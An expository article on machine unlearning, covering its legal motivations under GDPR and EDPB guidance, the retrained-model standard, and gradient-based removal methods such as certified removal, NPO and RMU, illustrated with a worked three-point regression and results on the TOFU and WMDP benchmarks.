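# Machine unlearning: whether specific information can be removed from a trained model

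## What unlearning is meant to remove

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose particular training data, facts or abilities without retraining it from scratch. The computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most early work responded to European law, which lets people ask companies to delete their personal data. A company that has trained a model on that data has to deal with the model as well as its database. Since then, unlearning has also been proposed for other purposes. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) describe it as a popular proposed remedy for model content that raises privacy, copyright or safety problems. They searched for papers on unlearning up to December 2024 and found 810, of which 428 were from 2024.

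### How a model comes to hold information

The models in question are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as an estimated age or a guess at the next word. The calculation uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models, which generate text, have billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the outputs are useless.

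Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one word is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The loss on a whole training set is the average over its examples.

Gradient descent lowers that average in small steps. For each parameter, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that one parameter rose a little. The list of all the slopes is the gradient, and a training step moves every parameter a short distance against its slope:

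θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training takes many thousands of steps.

Training does not store each example in a particular place. Each batch changes nearly all the parameters, by amounts that depend on where earlier batches left them, and later batches change the same parameters again in response to other examples. Deleting a customer's row from a database deletes the record, but in a network the customer's data survive only through their contribution to a great many parameter adjustments. Cooper and colleagues conclude that there is no clean way to find a training example in the parameters and delete it, though they acknowledge that some researchers claim to have located particular pieces of learned information inside networks. *Are we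 making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes tracing the influence of chosen data accurately and efficiently as an open problem, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among active research questions.

### Examples, facts and abilities

The narrowest target of unlearning is the influence of particular training examples. A 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used a model trained on photographs of faces to estimate people's ages. The organisers supposed that some of the people photographed had asked for their data to be deleted, and they could list the files whose influence had to be removed.

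A fact that appears in many examples is harder to define as a target for removal. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) uses the statement that Biden is the US president, which appeared in different words in news articles, books and casual text messages. Deleting one of these examples changes almost nothing, because the model can learn the same fact from the others. It is also unclear how much a request covers. Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden entails unlearning the colour of his cat. A model can also hold facts that appear in no example. From one sentence about Carlos going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that places Susan's home in Philadelphia, it may derive where Carlos will be on Thursday. Cooper and colleagues, who give this example, call such information latent, to distinguish it from information stated outright in the training data.

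An ability, such as working out the formula of a toxic molecule, is further along the same scale. Such formulas can be derived from a high-school chemistry course, even though no page of the course is dangerous. Cooper and colleagues admit that they cannot say where a complicated piece of latent information ends and an ability begins. The difference is still large in practice for someone writing a deletion list, because photographs can be listed by file name, while an ability may draw on thousands of harmless texts that the model also needs for other things.

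### Removal and suppression

Removal takes the influence of data out of a model's parameters. Suppression stops the model from outputting information that is still easy to recover from its parameters. According to Cooper and colleagues, researchers working on generative models now use "unlearning" to refer to both goals.

The sure way to remove training examples is to delete them from the dataset and train a new model. Some methods need less computation because they confine each example to one part of the model, so that only that part needs retraining. Others adjust the existing parameters to approximate retraining, with a proof that the result is close. Nearly all of these approximations were developed for models that sort inputs into fixed classes. Most methods for generative models try to change what the model outputs. Some train the model further to steer it away from certain answers,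 while others put a filter between the model and the user, which leaves the model unchanged. Cooper and colleagues find that these methods are more like alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend) than forgetting.

They use this to derive five mismatches between the methods and the goals of law and policy. One is that suppression is not a substitute for removal. If a statute requires a company to remove certain data from a model, a filter does not meet that requirement, because the data still shape the parameters.

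Removing material from a model does not guarantee that its outputs won't resemble that material. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data held no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, yet it produces pictures that resemble Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of Disney characters. Deleting more data raises the question of where to stop. Deleting every copyrighted image of Spiderman would still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, but deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would make the model worse for other uses.

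A model's outputs also depend on what the user types in, so removing information from the model may not keep it out of the outputs. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. If a user supplies that person's address and demographic details, the model may still reveal something about the person's health. Whether an output is harmful also depends on how people use it. The details of one chemical reaction may be innocuous to nearly every reader but give one reader the missing information needed to cause harm. Finally, removing one set of facts can have the side effect of changing a model's answers about others.

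These arguments rest on examples, and some are stronger than others. One picture of Mickey Mouse is enough to disprove a guarantee that removal prevents such outputs, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that removal could make similar outputs less likely. The point about downstream use applies to every technical safeguard, so it is a weak argument against unlearning in particular. The first two mismatches matter most for interpreting the research, because they mean that success at either goal doesn't imply success at the other.

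### The retrained reference

The forget set contains the training examples whose effect should be removed, or examples that stand in for a topic. The retain set contains the examples whose effect should stay. When the goal is to delete specific training examples, the exact standard is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch with the same procedure but without the forget set. Unlearning succeeds to the degree that the resulting model resembles this reference.

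Comparing one model with one other model would not settle the matter. Training involves chance in the starting values and in the order of the batches, so two runs on the same data end with somewhat different parameters. Researchers therefore compare two distributions: the models that retraining could produce, each with its probability, and the models that could come out of training on everything and then unlearning. The definition borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory that limits how far a published result may depend on any one person's data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) sets out the condition of closeness. Applied to unlearning and retraining, it holds for given numbers ε and δ if, for every set S of possible models,

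Pr[unlearning yields a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retraining yields a model in S] + δ

Pr[retraining yields a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearning yields a model in S] + δ

S can be any property one could check in a model, such as "completes this sentence with Susan's phone number". ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. Suppose that retraining yields a model with the property 10 percent of the time, and that ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, unlearning must then yield such a model between about 8 and 12 percent of the time.

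With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the two inequalities become an equality, so every set of models has the same probability under both procedures. No test, however much computing power it uses, can do better than chance at telling which procedure produced a given model. This is called exact unlearning, and it allows two runs to end with different parameters. Anything looser is called approximate unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues, in their report on the NeurIPS competition, give a limit on how well any test can distinguish the two procedures in that case. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a test that mistakes only 5 percent of unlearned models for retrained ones must mistake at least 93 percent of retrained models for unlearned ones.

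There are few proofs that a procedure meets the standard. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that they exist for convex models, whose loss has a single valley, and for other models only when the training process is changed or the assumptions are highly simplified. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) still assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Most work uses experiments to estimate how much the unlearned model differs from a retrained one. There is also an argument that closeness to a retrained model proves nothing to an outsider, since different datasets can lead to the same parameters.

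### Why the standard fits examples better than facts

A retrained model may answer correctly about the forget set, because it generalises from the examples it kept. An unlearned model that matches it should answer correctly too. Only the additional knowledge that came from training on those examples has to go. For a single example, with input x and label y, there is a measure of this, the memorisation score:

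Pr[a model trained on all the data gives y for x] − Pr[a model trained without this example gives y for x]

Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the score with a picture of a cat labeled "chair". The picture scores high because a model that never trained on it would not call it a chair. An ordinary picture of a cat, one among thousands, scores near zero, so deleting it should leave the model almost unchanged.

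Suppose the forget set contains a thousand texts about the presidency, out of the millions that name the president. A model retrained without those texts would still know the president's name, so an unlearning procedure that matches it perfectly would leave that fact in place. This is reasonable if the goal is to honor a request to delete the texts, but it doesn't help if the goal is to remove the fact.

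Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of given examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of the whole concept that the examples represent. Their reference for removing a concept is a model trained without any example of it. The two goals coincide if the forget set includes every example of the concept, but if it includes only some, a method has to generalise from those to the rest. They cite experiments on corrupted training data by Goel and colleagues (2024), in which methods built for complete forget sets failed badly when the set held only some of the corrupted examples. Most of the literature still uses "unlearning" for both goals, so readers have to work out which one an experiment tested.

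When the target is an ability, there may be no suitable retrained model to compare against. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, the skill of finding outlines in a picture. It can arise from many different training examples, so it is unclear which pictures to leave out when retraining. They exclude such general abilities from their definition. Language models add a practical difficulty, because the researchers who try to unlearn something often did not train the model and do not know what it was trained on. Their forget set may consist of texts that the model never saw. The set then only represents a topic, and there is no retrained model to compare the result with.

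### The demands behind the work

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Unlearning researchers commonly take this right to cover trained models as well as databases, though Cooper and colleagues say this is still debated. If it does cover models, destroying a whole model at one person's request would be extreme, and retraining for every request would cost too much, although Liu points out that a company could collect requests and satisfy them together at its next scheduled retraining. There is also some legal support for suppressing information without deleting it. According to Cooper and colleagues, a 2019 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice called for Google to hide certain search results from users in the member states, but did not necessarily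 require it to delete the underlying data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood must be insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that queries would bring out such data, intentionally or not. The assessment must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used". If a developer trained a model unlawfully and then made it anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation, so long as that operation involves no personal data. If personal data remain in the model, the consequences depend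 on the case. Authorities can impose measures such as fines, according to Velli's (2024) summary, and people whose data a company processed unlawfully can request erasure under Article 17.

This test depends on what someone could recover from the model, however the model was produced, so it differs from both removal and suppression. A retrained model could still fail, because other documents in the retain set may mention the same person. A query filter would not stop someone who has the parameters from extracting the information.

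Two draft guidelines from July 2026 may clarify the position. Mondaq's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026) explains that, under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the risk of identifying someone need not be zero, and the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) lists three criteria: the data do not single out an individual's record, nobody can link the record to another dataset by means they are reasonably likely to use, and the data permit no specific and meaningful inference. If authorities apply the last criterion to models, it would be very hard for a neural network to meet, because neural networks are built to draw inferences from their training data. Consultation on the draft runs until 30 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Privacy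 Corner* (2026). The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), recommends action before training, such as filtering what a company collects and using synthetic data in place of real data.

Copyright owners want their works out of models, or at least out of the outputs. Copyright protects expression but not ideas or facts. American courts ask whether a copy is "substantially similar" in expression to the original, which no formula can decide. Removing a newspaper's articles from the training data would leave quotations and paraphrases of them elsewhere in the data, which the newspaper could not list. A filter against Spiderman blocks too much, including parodies that the law may permit, and it has to hold information about Spiderman to work. Cooper and colleagues reject the use of retraining as evidence in a trial that the plaintiff's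 work did not cause the disputed picture. A model retrained without the work may still draw the picture because other copies or derivative works remain in the training data, and two training runs on the same data can give different outputs anyway. Courts have also had to rule on whether the parameters themselves contain copies of works.

Hazardous knowledge is the most recent of the three concerns. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, singled out models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A 2024 international scientific report by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues identified unlearning as a way to remove such capabilities from a model. No individual has a right to demand this removal. Liu concluded in 2024 that formal guarantees are less necessary here, since people already deploy models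 that they judge safe enough on evidence such as WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This looser standard suits outdated facts and rude language better than weapons, because the people most likely to try to recover weapons knowledge are the ones its removal is meant to stop. Much of this knowledge is also latent, assembled from ordinary chemistry and biology, so nobody can write down the forget set that would have to be absent for unlearning to succeed.

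## How gradient-based unlearning changes a model

Most unlearning methods for neural networks start from the trained parameters and take further gradient steps. These steps are hard to check in a large model because nobody knows what parameters retraining would have produced. In a regression with three data points and one parameter, one line of arithmetic gives the retrained parameter.

### A regression with a known answer

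The data points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The model is y = wx, a straight line through the origin, and its slope w is the only parameter. Least squares picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

w = (1×1 + 2×2 + 3×6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

Let (3, 6) be the forget set. Retraining on the other two points gives w = 5/5 = 1, and the resulting line passes through both. Unlearning should therefore move w from 1.643 to 1.

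Gradient ascent tries to do this by raising the error on the forget example. Half the squared error on (3, 6) is ½(3w − 6)², and its gradient is 3(3w − 6), or about −3.214 at the trained value of w. An ascent step adds a multiple of this gradient to w. With a step size of 1/5, the result is exactly right:

23/14 + (1/5) × (−45/14) = 23/14 − 9/14 = 1

The direction is right because the gradients of all the examples add up to zero where training ends. The retained examples' gradient there is +3.214, so gradient ascent on the forget example is the same as gradient descent on the retained ones. The step size is right because 5 is the curvature of the retained examples' loss, the rate at which its slope changes with w (1² + 2² = 5). The slope starts at 3.214 and falls by 5 for each unit w moves, so it reaches zero after 0.643 units. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a Newton step, which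 reaches the bottom of any parabola in one move.

After that first step, the gradient is zero on the retained examples but has grown to −9 on the forget example. A second step of the same size takes w to −0.8, a third to −5.84 and a fourth to about −20. Half the squared error on (3, 6) is 0.57 before the first step, 4.5 after it, 35 after the second and 277 after the third. The correct value is 4.5, the error of a model trained without that point, but nothing in the calculation identifies it as the value at which to stop.

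The forget example's gradient doesn't determine the step size or the stopping point. The example's own curvature is 9, but a step of 1/9 ends at about 1.286, a little over halfway to the right answer. The number 5 comes from the retained data, so a local method, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, could find the right answer here only by luck. In a neural network, the right change may also depend on the order of the earlier training steps.

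### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned the Newton step into an unlearning method with a proof. The proof covers linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, if the loss is convex and training includes a penalty on large weights. To delete an example, they update the trained parameters w* as follows:

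w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient. H is the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. In the regression above, which has no penalty, Δ is −3.214 and H is 5, so the formula gives w⁻ = 1. Guo and colleagues show that the step is always exact for least squares, so it is exact unlearning as defined in the previous section.

Logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, is harder because its curvature changes as the weights change. One Newton step then lands near the minimum and leaves a small gradient behind. If no input has a length above 1, the size of this leftover gradient is at most

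1 / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. More data or a stronger penalty therefore makes the step more accurate.

However, a small error can still reveal the deleted example. Guo and colleagues describe a dataset in which each input feature occurs in only one example. If that example is absent, training leaves the feature's weight at exactly zero, so a weight of 0.001 shows that the example was once there. They add a random linear term to the loss during the original training, before anyone asks for a deletion. This term hides the leftover gradient, up to a limit. Each deletion adds to the total possible error, and the developer has to retrain once that total passes the limit.

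The noise somewhat reduces accuracy. In one experiment, a linear classifier sorted images of scenes using features from a network trained on public data. The noise lowered its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent but allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to train the classifier. In another experiment, on handwritten 3s and 8s, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest updates. Examples like these also tend to get high memorisation scores.

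The method does not carry over to whole neural networks. It requires inverting the Hessian, which has one row and one column per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need a matrix with 49 quintillion entries. Guo and colleagues also list non-convex models as unsupported. They instead certify deletion only from the last, linear layer, and train the earlier layers either on public data or under differential privacy. On photographs of house numbers, training the earlier layers under differential privacy gave 71.2 percent accuracy at a strict privacy setting (ε of about 0.1), compared with 22.7 percent for a network trained entirely under differential privacy.

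*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) extends the guarantee to larger linear models. It studies logistic regression in which the number of features, p, grows with the number of examples. When the number of deleted examples is fixed, the error shrinks in proportion to p^−0.5 after one Newton step and p^−1.5 after two. The second step helps because it recomputes the gradient on the retained data. In the three-point regression, that gradient would be zero, so a second step would leave w at 1.

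*SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes attempts to approximate the Hessian for language models using little computation. One, by Jia and colleagues, uses an optimiser called Sophia. The approximation can make the steps more precise, but it doesn't provide the guarantee.

### Missing targets

In the regression, someone who knew that the error on (3, 6) should end at 4.5 could stop there. For a neural network, finding the right value would require the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to replace. *Attribute-to-Delete* calls this the missing targets problem.

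An alternative is to train only on the retained data. This works in the regression, where descent on (1, 1) and (2, 2) converges to w = 1. But a large network usually has a very low loss on the retained data already. Its gradient there is close to zero, so more training barely changes its predictions on the forget set. Many methods therefore add gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent assumes that the loss on every forgotten example should rise, but a model retrained without those examples may still do well on some of them. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Park and colleagues) gives an example from Harry Potter, "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more", which resembles sentences in other novels and in legal cases. Retraining can also raise the loss on retained examples that resemble the deleted ones, so a method that holds their loss down would move away from the retrained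 model.

Even when the loss should rise, it should rise by different amounts for different examples. *Attribute-to-Delete* shows this with SCRUB, a method that raises the error on the forget set while maintaining performance on the retain set. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, the researchers checked how well the unlearned models' outputs fit among those of many retrained models. For some photographs, the outputs reached a good fit early and then overshot it while the outputs for others were still approaching it, so no single stopping time worked for all the photographs.

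Their remedy is to estimate the missing targets. Data attribution is a family of methods that predict how a model's output would change if its training data were different. In the simplest version, each training example i has a number βᵢ(x), its contribution to the output on an input x. The estimated output of the retrained model is then

(current output on x) − (sum of βᵢ(x) over the forget set)

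The next step is to train the existing model to match these estimates on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. In the regression, the target output at x = 3 is 3. Gradient descent on ½(3w − 3)² with the earlier step size of 1/5 takes w from 1.643 to 0.486, then 1.411, then 0.671, and w eventually settles at 1. Each update overshoots 1, but because the loss has a target, the next update moves w back toward it.

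When the researchers used the outputs of real retrained models as targets, matching them took less than 5 percent of the computation of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60 percent to do as well on the forget set. Estimated targets worked nearly as well as the real ones. These figures exclude the computation needed to make the estimates, for which the researchers trained between 1,000 and 40,000 additional models. This has to be done only once for each training set, but they describe the computation as prohibitive outside small-scale settings. A faster attribution method called TRAK gave worse results. All the tests were on image classifiers, and the methods below for language models don't use such targets.

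### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent on a language model takes only the forget set as input. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Each step changes the parameters θ in the direction that raises the loss on y:

θ′ = θ + η ∇[−log π(y|x)]

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the data to be forgotten, which should roughly undo the training that lowered it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why this goes wrong. In a simple classifier, the gradient for the correct answer's weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that answer. If p is 0.9, the factor is 0.1, and if p is 0.01, it is 0.99. The updates therefore get larger as the model becomes less likely to give the answer. The loss, −log p, also grows without limit as p approaches zero. For logistic regression, under some conditions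 on the data, the paper proves that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

In a language model, the parameters that make an unwanted sentence likely also produce ordinary grammar. As unlearning moves them further from their original values, the model loses the ability to write. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. They observed it on TOFU, a test with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, any information a model has about them must come from the test data. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, on all 200 authors and then tried to remove the information about 1, 5 or 10 percent of them.

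They used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's answers with those of a retrained model, and counted forgetting as meaningful if the p-value was above 0.05. This is a fairly lenient standard, since a high p-value only means the test did not detect a difference. With 1 percent of the authors in the forget set, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then got much worse. With 5 or 10 percent, its p-value never rose above 0.05. If training continued, the outputs became gibberish. Stopping early can prevent the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

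### Gradient difference

Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set. It minimises the sum

(average of log π(y|x) over the forget set) + λ × (average of −log π(y|x) over the retain set)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. A common variant replaces that term with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text, so that the original model serves as the standard.

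The regression shows a problem with this sum. The retained points contribute a curvature of 5λ, and the forget point contributes −9. If λ is 1, the total is −4, so there is no minimum and w still runs away. Once λ is above 1.8, a minimum exists at

w = (5λ − 18) / (5λ − 9)

At λ = 2 this gives −8, at λ = 10 about 0.78, and at λ = 100 about 0.98. The method approaches the right answer only when λ is so large that the ascent term has little effect. In the regression one could drop that term, but in a large network it may be the only part of the sum that changes the answers the model is meant to forget. The developer has to choose λ and the stopping time by trial and error.

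Results on language models are consistent with this. On TOFU, adding the retain term usually improved gradient ascent. But when the forget set contained 1 percent of the authors, the combination peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed, just as plain ascent did.

Ren and colleagues describe several attempts to reduce the conflict between the two terms. Bu and colleagues scale both gradients to length 1 before subtracting one from the other. Unless the two gradients point in the same direction, a small enough step then lowers the retained loss and raises the forget loss. The scaling also keeps the larger gradient from dominating. Kim and colleagues freeze the parameters that matter most for general ability and apply ascent only to those tied to the forget set. Zhong and colleagues trace part of the conflict to momentum, the running average of past gradients that most training programs use,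 and keep a separate average for each term. Other researchers apply ascent only to selected samples or words.

### Substitute answers

Developers can also train the model to give a different answer. For each prompt x in the forget set, the developer supplies a substitute answer ỹ and minimises −log π(ỹ|x) by gradient descent. This loss cannot fall below zero, so it doesn't diverge as the loss in gradient ascent does. The probability of the old answer falls because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

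In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich used this approach to try to make a language model forget Harry Potter. According to Zhang and colleagues, the pair generated replacement text using language models and carefully designed prompts, then trained on that text in the usual way. The replacements have to be crafted by hand so that they sound sensible without containing the true information. Using "I don't know" as the substitute answer to every question takes less work.

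Models trained to give a substitute answer such as "I don't know" tend to overuse it. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that they also gave this answer to common-sense questions. A model retrained without the data would not have seen TOFU's invented authors but would have learned how biographies usually go, so it would probably give a fluent wrong answer when asked about one. The developer chooses the substitute answer without reference to what retraining would produce.

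It is also unclear what happens to the original information. Training rewards the model for giving the new answer to the training prompts, and the model can do that without losing the old one. Ren and colleagues therefore classify training on refusals and on incorrect answers as suppression, and they classify gradient ascent and its variants as methods intended for removal. They add that a growing body of research casts doubt on whether the methods intended for removal remove anything.

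### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the idea of lowering the probability of the forgotten answer but reduces the push as that probability falls. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. NPO treats every text in the forget set as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. With r for the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, the loss on one example is

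(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1, so the weight W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to about 0.67 when the answer's probability has halved, 0.18 when it is a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.89 at a tenth, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their logistic regression setting, NPO's parameters drift away in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, which is far slower than under gradient ascent.

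On TOFU, with 5 percent of the authors in the forget set, only methods based on NPO passed the 0.05 threshold. With 10 percent, only NPO combined with a retain term passed it while keeping most of the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues then removed 50 and 90 percent of the authors, after tuning the weight of the retain term for each case. They were surprised that a moderate retain term also improved the forgetting. They suggest that it preserves the form of the answers while NPO changes the names and facts, which is roughly how a retrained model would answer. Too large a retain term made the forgetting worse.

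The slowdown does not solve the missing targets problem, because r compares the model with the original model instead of a retrained one. Suppose the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, and a retrained model would give it 0.6 because the fact appears in other texts. When the probability reaches 0.6, W is still 0.8 at β = 1, so NPO keeps lowering the probability. If a retrained model would instead give the answer a probability of one in a million, W is close to zero long before the probability falls that far. W can also drop after a slight change to each word's probability in a long answer, since the probability of a 20-word answer falls to a tenth if each word becomes about 11 percent less likely.

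*Simplicity Prevails* describes a related fault, which it calls reference model bias. Because NPO compares each answer with its original probability, it spreads the unlearning effort unevenly over examples of different difficulty. The weights also do little to smooth the early steps, since every example starts with a weight of 1. The paper proposes a simpler variant, SimNPO, to correct both problems. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), standard NPO also leaves the parameters in a narrow dip of the loss, where small further changes can undo the unlearning. One response is to train the model to withstand the worst small change to its parameters.

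### Redirecting activations

The methods so far change the probabilities of particular answers. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the calculation partway through the model. Each layer of a language model turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU trains a few layers so that text about the forbidden topic produces meaningless activations. For forget text and retain text respectively, it minimises

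‖new activations − c·u‖² and ‖new activations − original activations‖²

where u is a random vector that stays the same throughout, and c sets its length. The total loss is the first term plus a multiple of the second. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss cannot fall below zero, so the forget text has a definite end point. The end point is arbitrary, though, as no retrained model would have random activations for biology.

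Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested a version they call CUT, which uses a less arbitrary direction. They found the direction by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that casts it as a novice in some field with those on a prompt that casts it as an expert. They pushed the activations on forget text from expert towards novice. Their forget sets were biology papers and software documents related to the test questions, but did not include the questions. They computed the loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

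The table shows their results in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. Guessing gives a score of 25 on both MMLU and WMDP. LLMU combines gradient ascent, substitute answers and a retaining penalty.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| with SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
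| with CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| with CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

LLMU damaged general knowledge more than the knowledge it was meant to remove. Zephyr-7B lost about 40 percent of its MMLU margin above guessing, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible. CUT reduced scores on hazardous knowledge close to the level of guessing, and lowered MMLU by 1.5 points on the smaller model and 3.9 on the larger one.

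These averages barely reflect large losses in subjects close to the removed material, because MMLU covers 57 subjects. CUT mostly preserved college biology and college computer science, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removed introductory knowledge it should have kept. This happened partly because the retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use instead, but found that CUT worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because training on similar text taught the model what it was supposed to lose. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

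Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the answers from the activations, and it did hardly better than guessing. They took this as evidence that CUT did more than hide the knowledge. Ren and colleagues nonetheless classify RMU and similar methods as suppression, and later researchers have recovered supposedly removed abilities from models treated with every existing method.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features they encode, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in those activations. Its variant, SRMU, disturbs selected features. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues that nobody can interpret the changes RMU makes to the parameters. It instead uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that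 separates activations into features people can examine.

### Restricting which parameters change

Most of these methods do some damage to other abilities and then try to repair it with a retain term. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, try to avoid the damage. At each step, they compute two gradients for every parameter, one from a loss that falls as the model forgets and one from the ordinary loss on the retain set. The unlearning update changes a parameter only if the two gradients have the same sign.

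If both gradients are positive, lowering the parameter a little reduces both losses. If one is positive and the other negative, any change that helps forgetting harms the retained abilities. In the regression, both gradients are +3.214 at the start, so the rule allows w to move from 1.643 towards 1. At w = 1 the retained gradient is zero, and below 1 it is negative while the unlearning gradient is still positive. The rule then blocks further ascent, so the retained data provide a stopping point, which the forget example could not. If w has gone too far, ordinary training on the retained points brings it back to 1.

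This protection is weaker in a network. A gradient describes the effect of only very small changes, so a larger step can raise the retained loss even when the signs agree. The signs also come from a sample of the retain set, so abilities missing from that sample are not protected. Sondej and colleagues reduce sampling noise by using a running average of the retained gradients.

MUDMAN has two other main parts. First, it regularly copies the model, trains the copy on the forget set, and computes the unlearning gradients on the copy. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary unlearning only deactivates the relevant parts of a network, after which gradients no longer reach them, and that training the copy reactivates those parts. Second, MUDMAN scales each unlearning gradient to a fixed length, because the gradients otherwise shrink and unlearning slows down. In their main experiments,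 Sondej and colleagues changed only the first layer of each of the model's feed-forward blocks, because changes elsewhere harmed general performance more.

The experiments used three models with between 14 million and about 1 billion parameters. One task was to remove the ability to write Python code, and another was to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Limits on how far other abilities could decline were set in advance. In the Python task, a run was rejected if the loss on the retain set rose by more than 0.05, which corresponds to a fall of about 5 percent in the typical probability of the correct next word. In the biology task, accuracy on MMLU, excluding questions on biology and health, could fall by at most one percentage point.

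Within these limits, MUDMAN beat an earlier method called TAR by 40 percent on a measure of how well the forgetting survived further training. The sign rule accounted for most of the difference. The comparison used a simplified TAR without its usual first stage, so it doesn't show that MUDMAN would beat the complete method. Leaving out the biology and health questions is also a significant limitation, because CUT did the most damage in subjects close to the target. All three models are much smaller than the 34-billion-parameter model on which Li and colleagues tested CUT.

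Researchers were still looking for more selective changes in 2026. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that moving the parameters far from their original values does not make unlearning robust, because the changes may fall on parameters that the retained abilities need. It proposes a score for how much the changes concentrate on parameters that matter for the forget set, and a method that concentrates them there from the start. It also argues that a model that has lost its general abilities should not count as robust, however little of the forgotten material it recovers.

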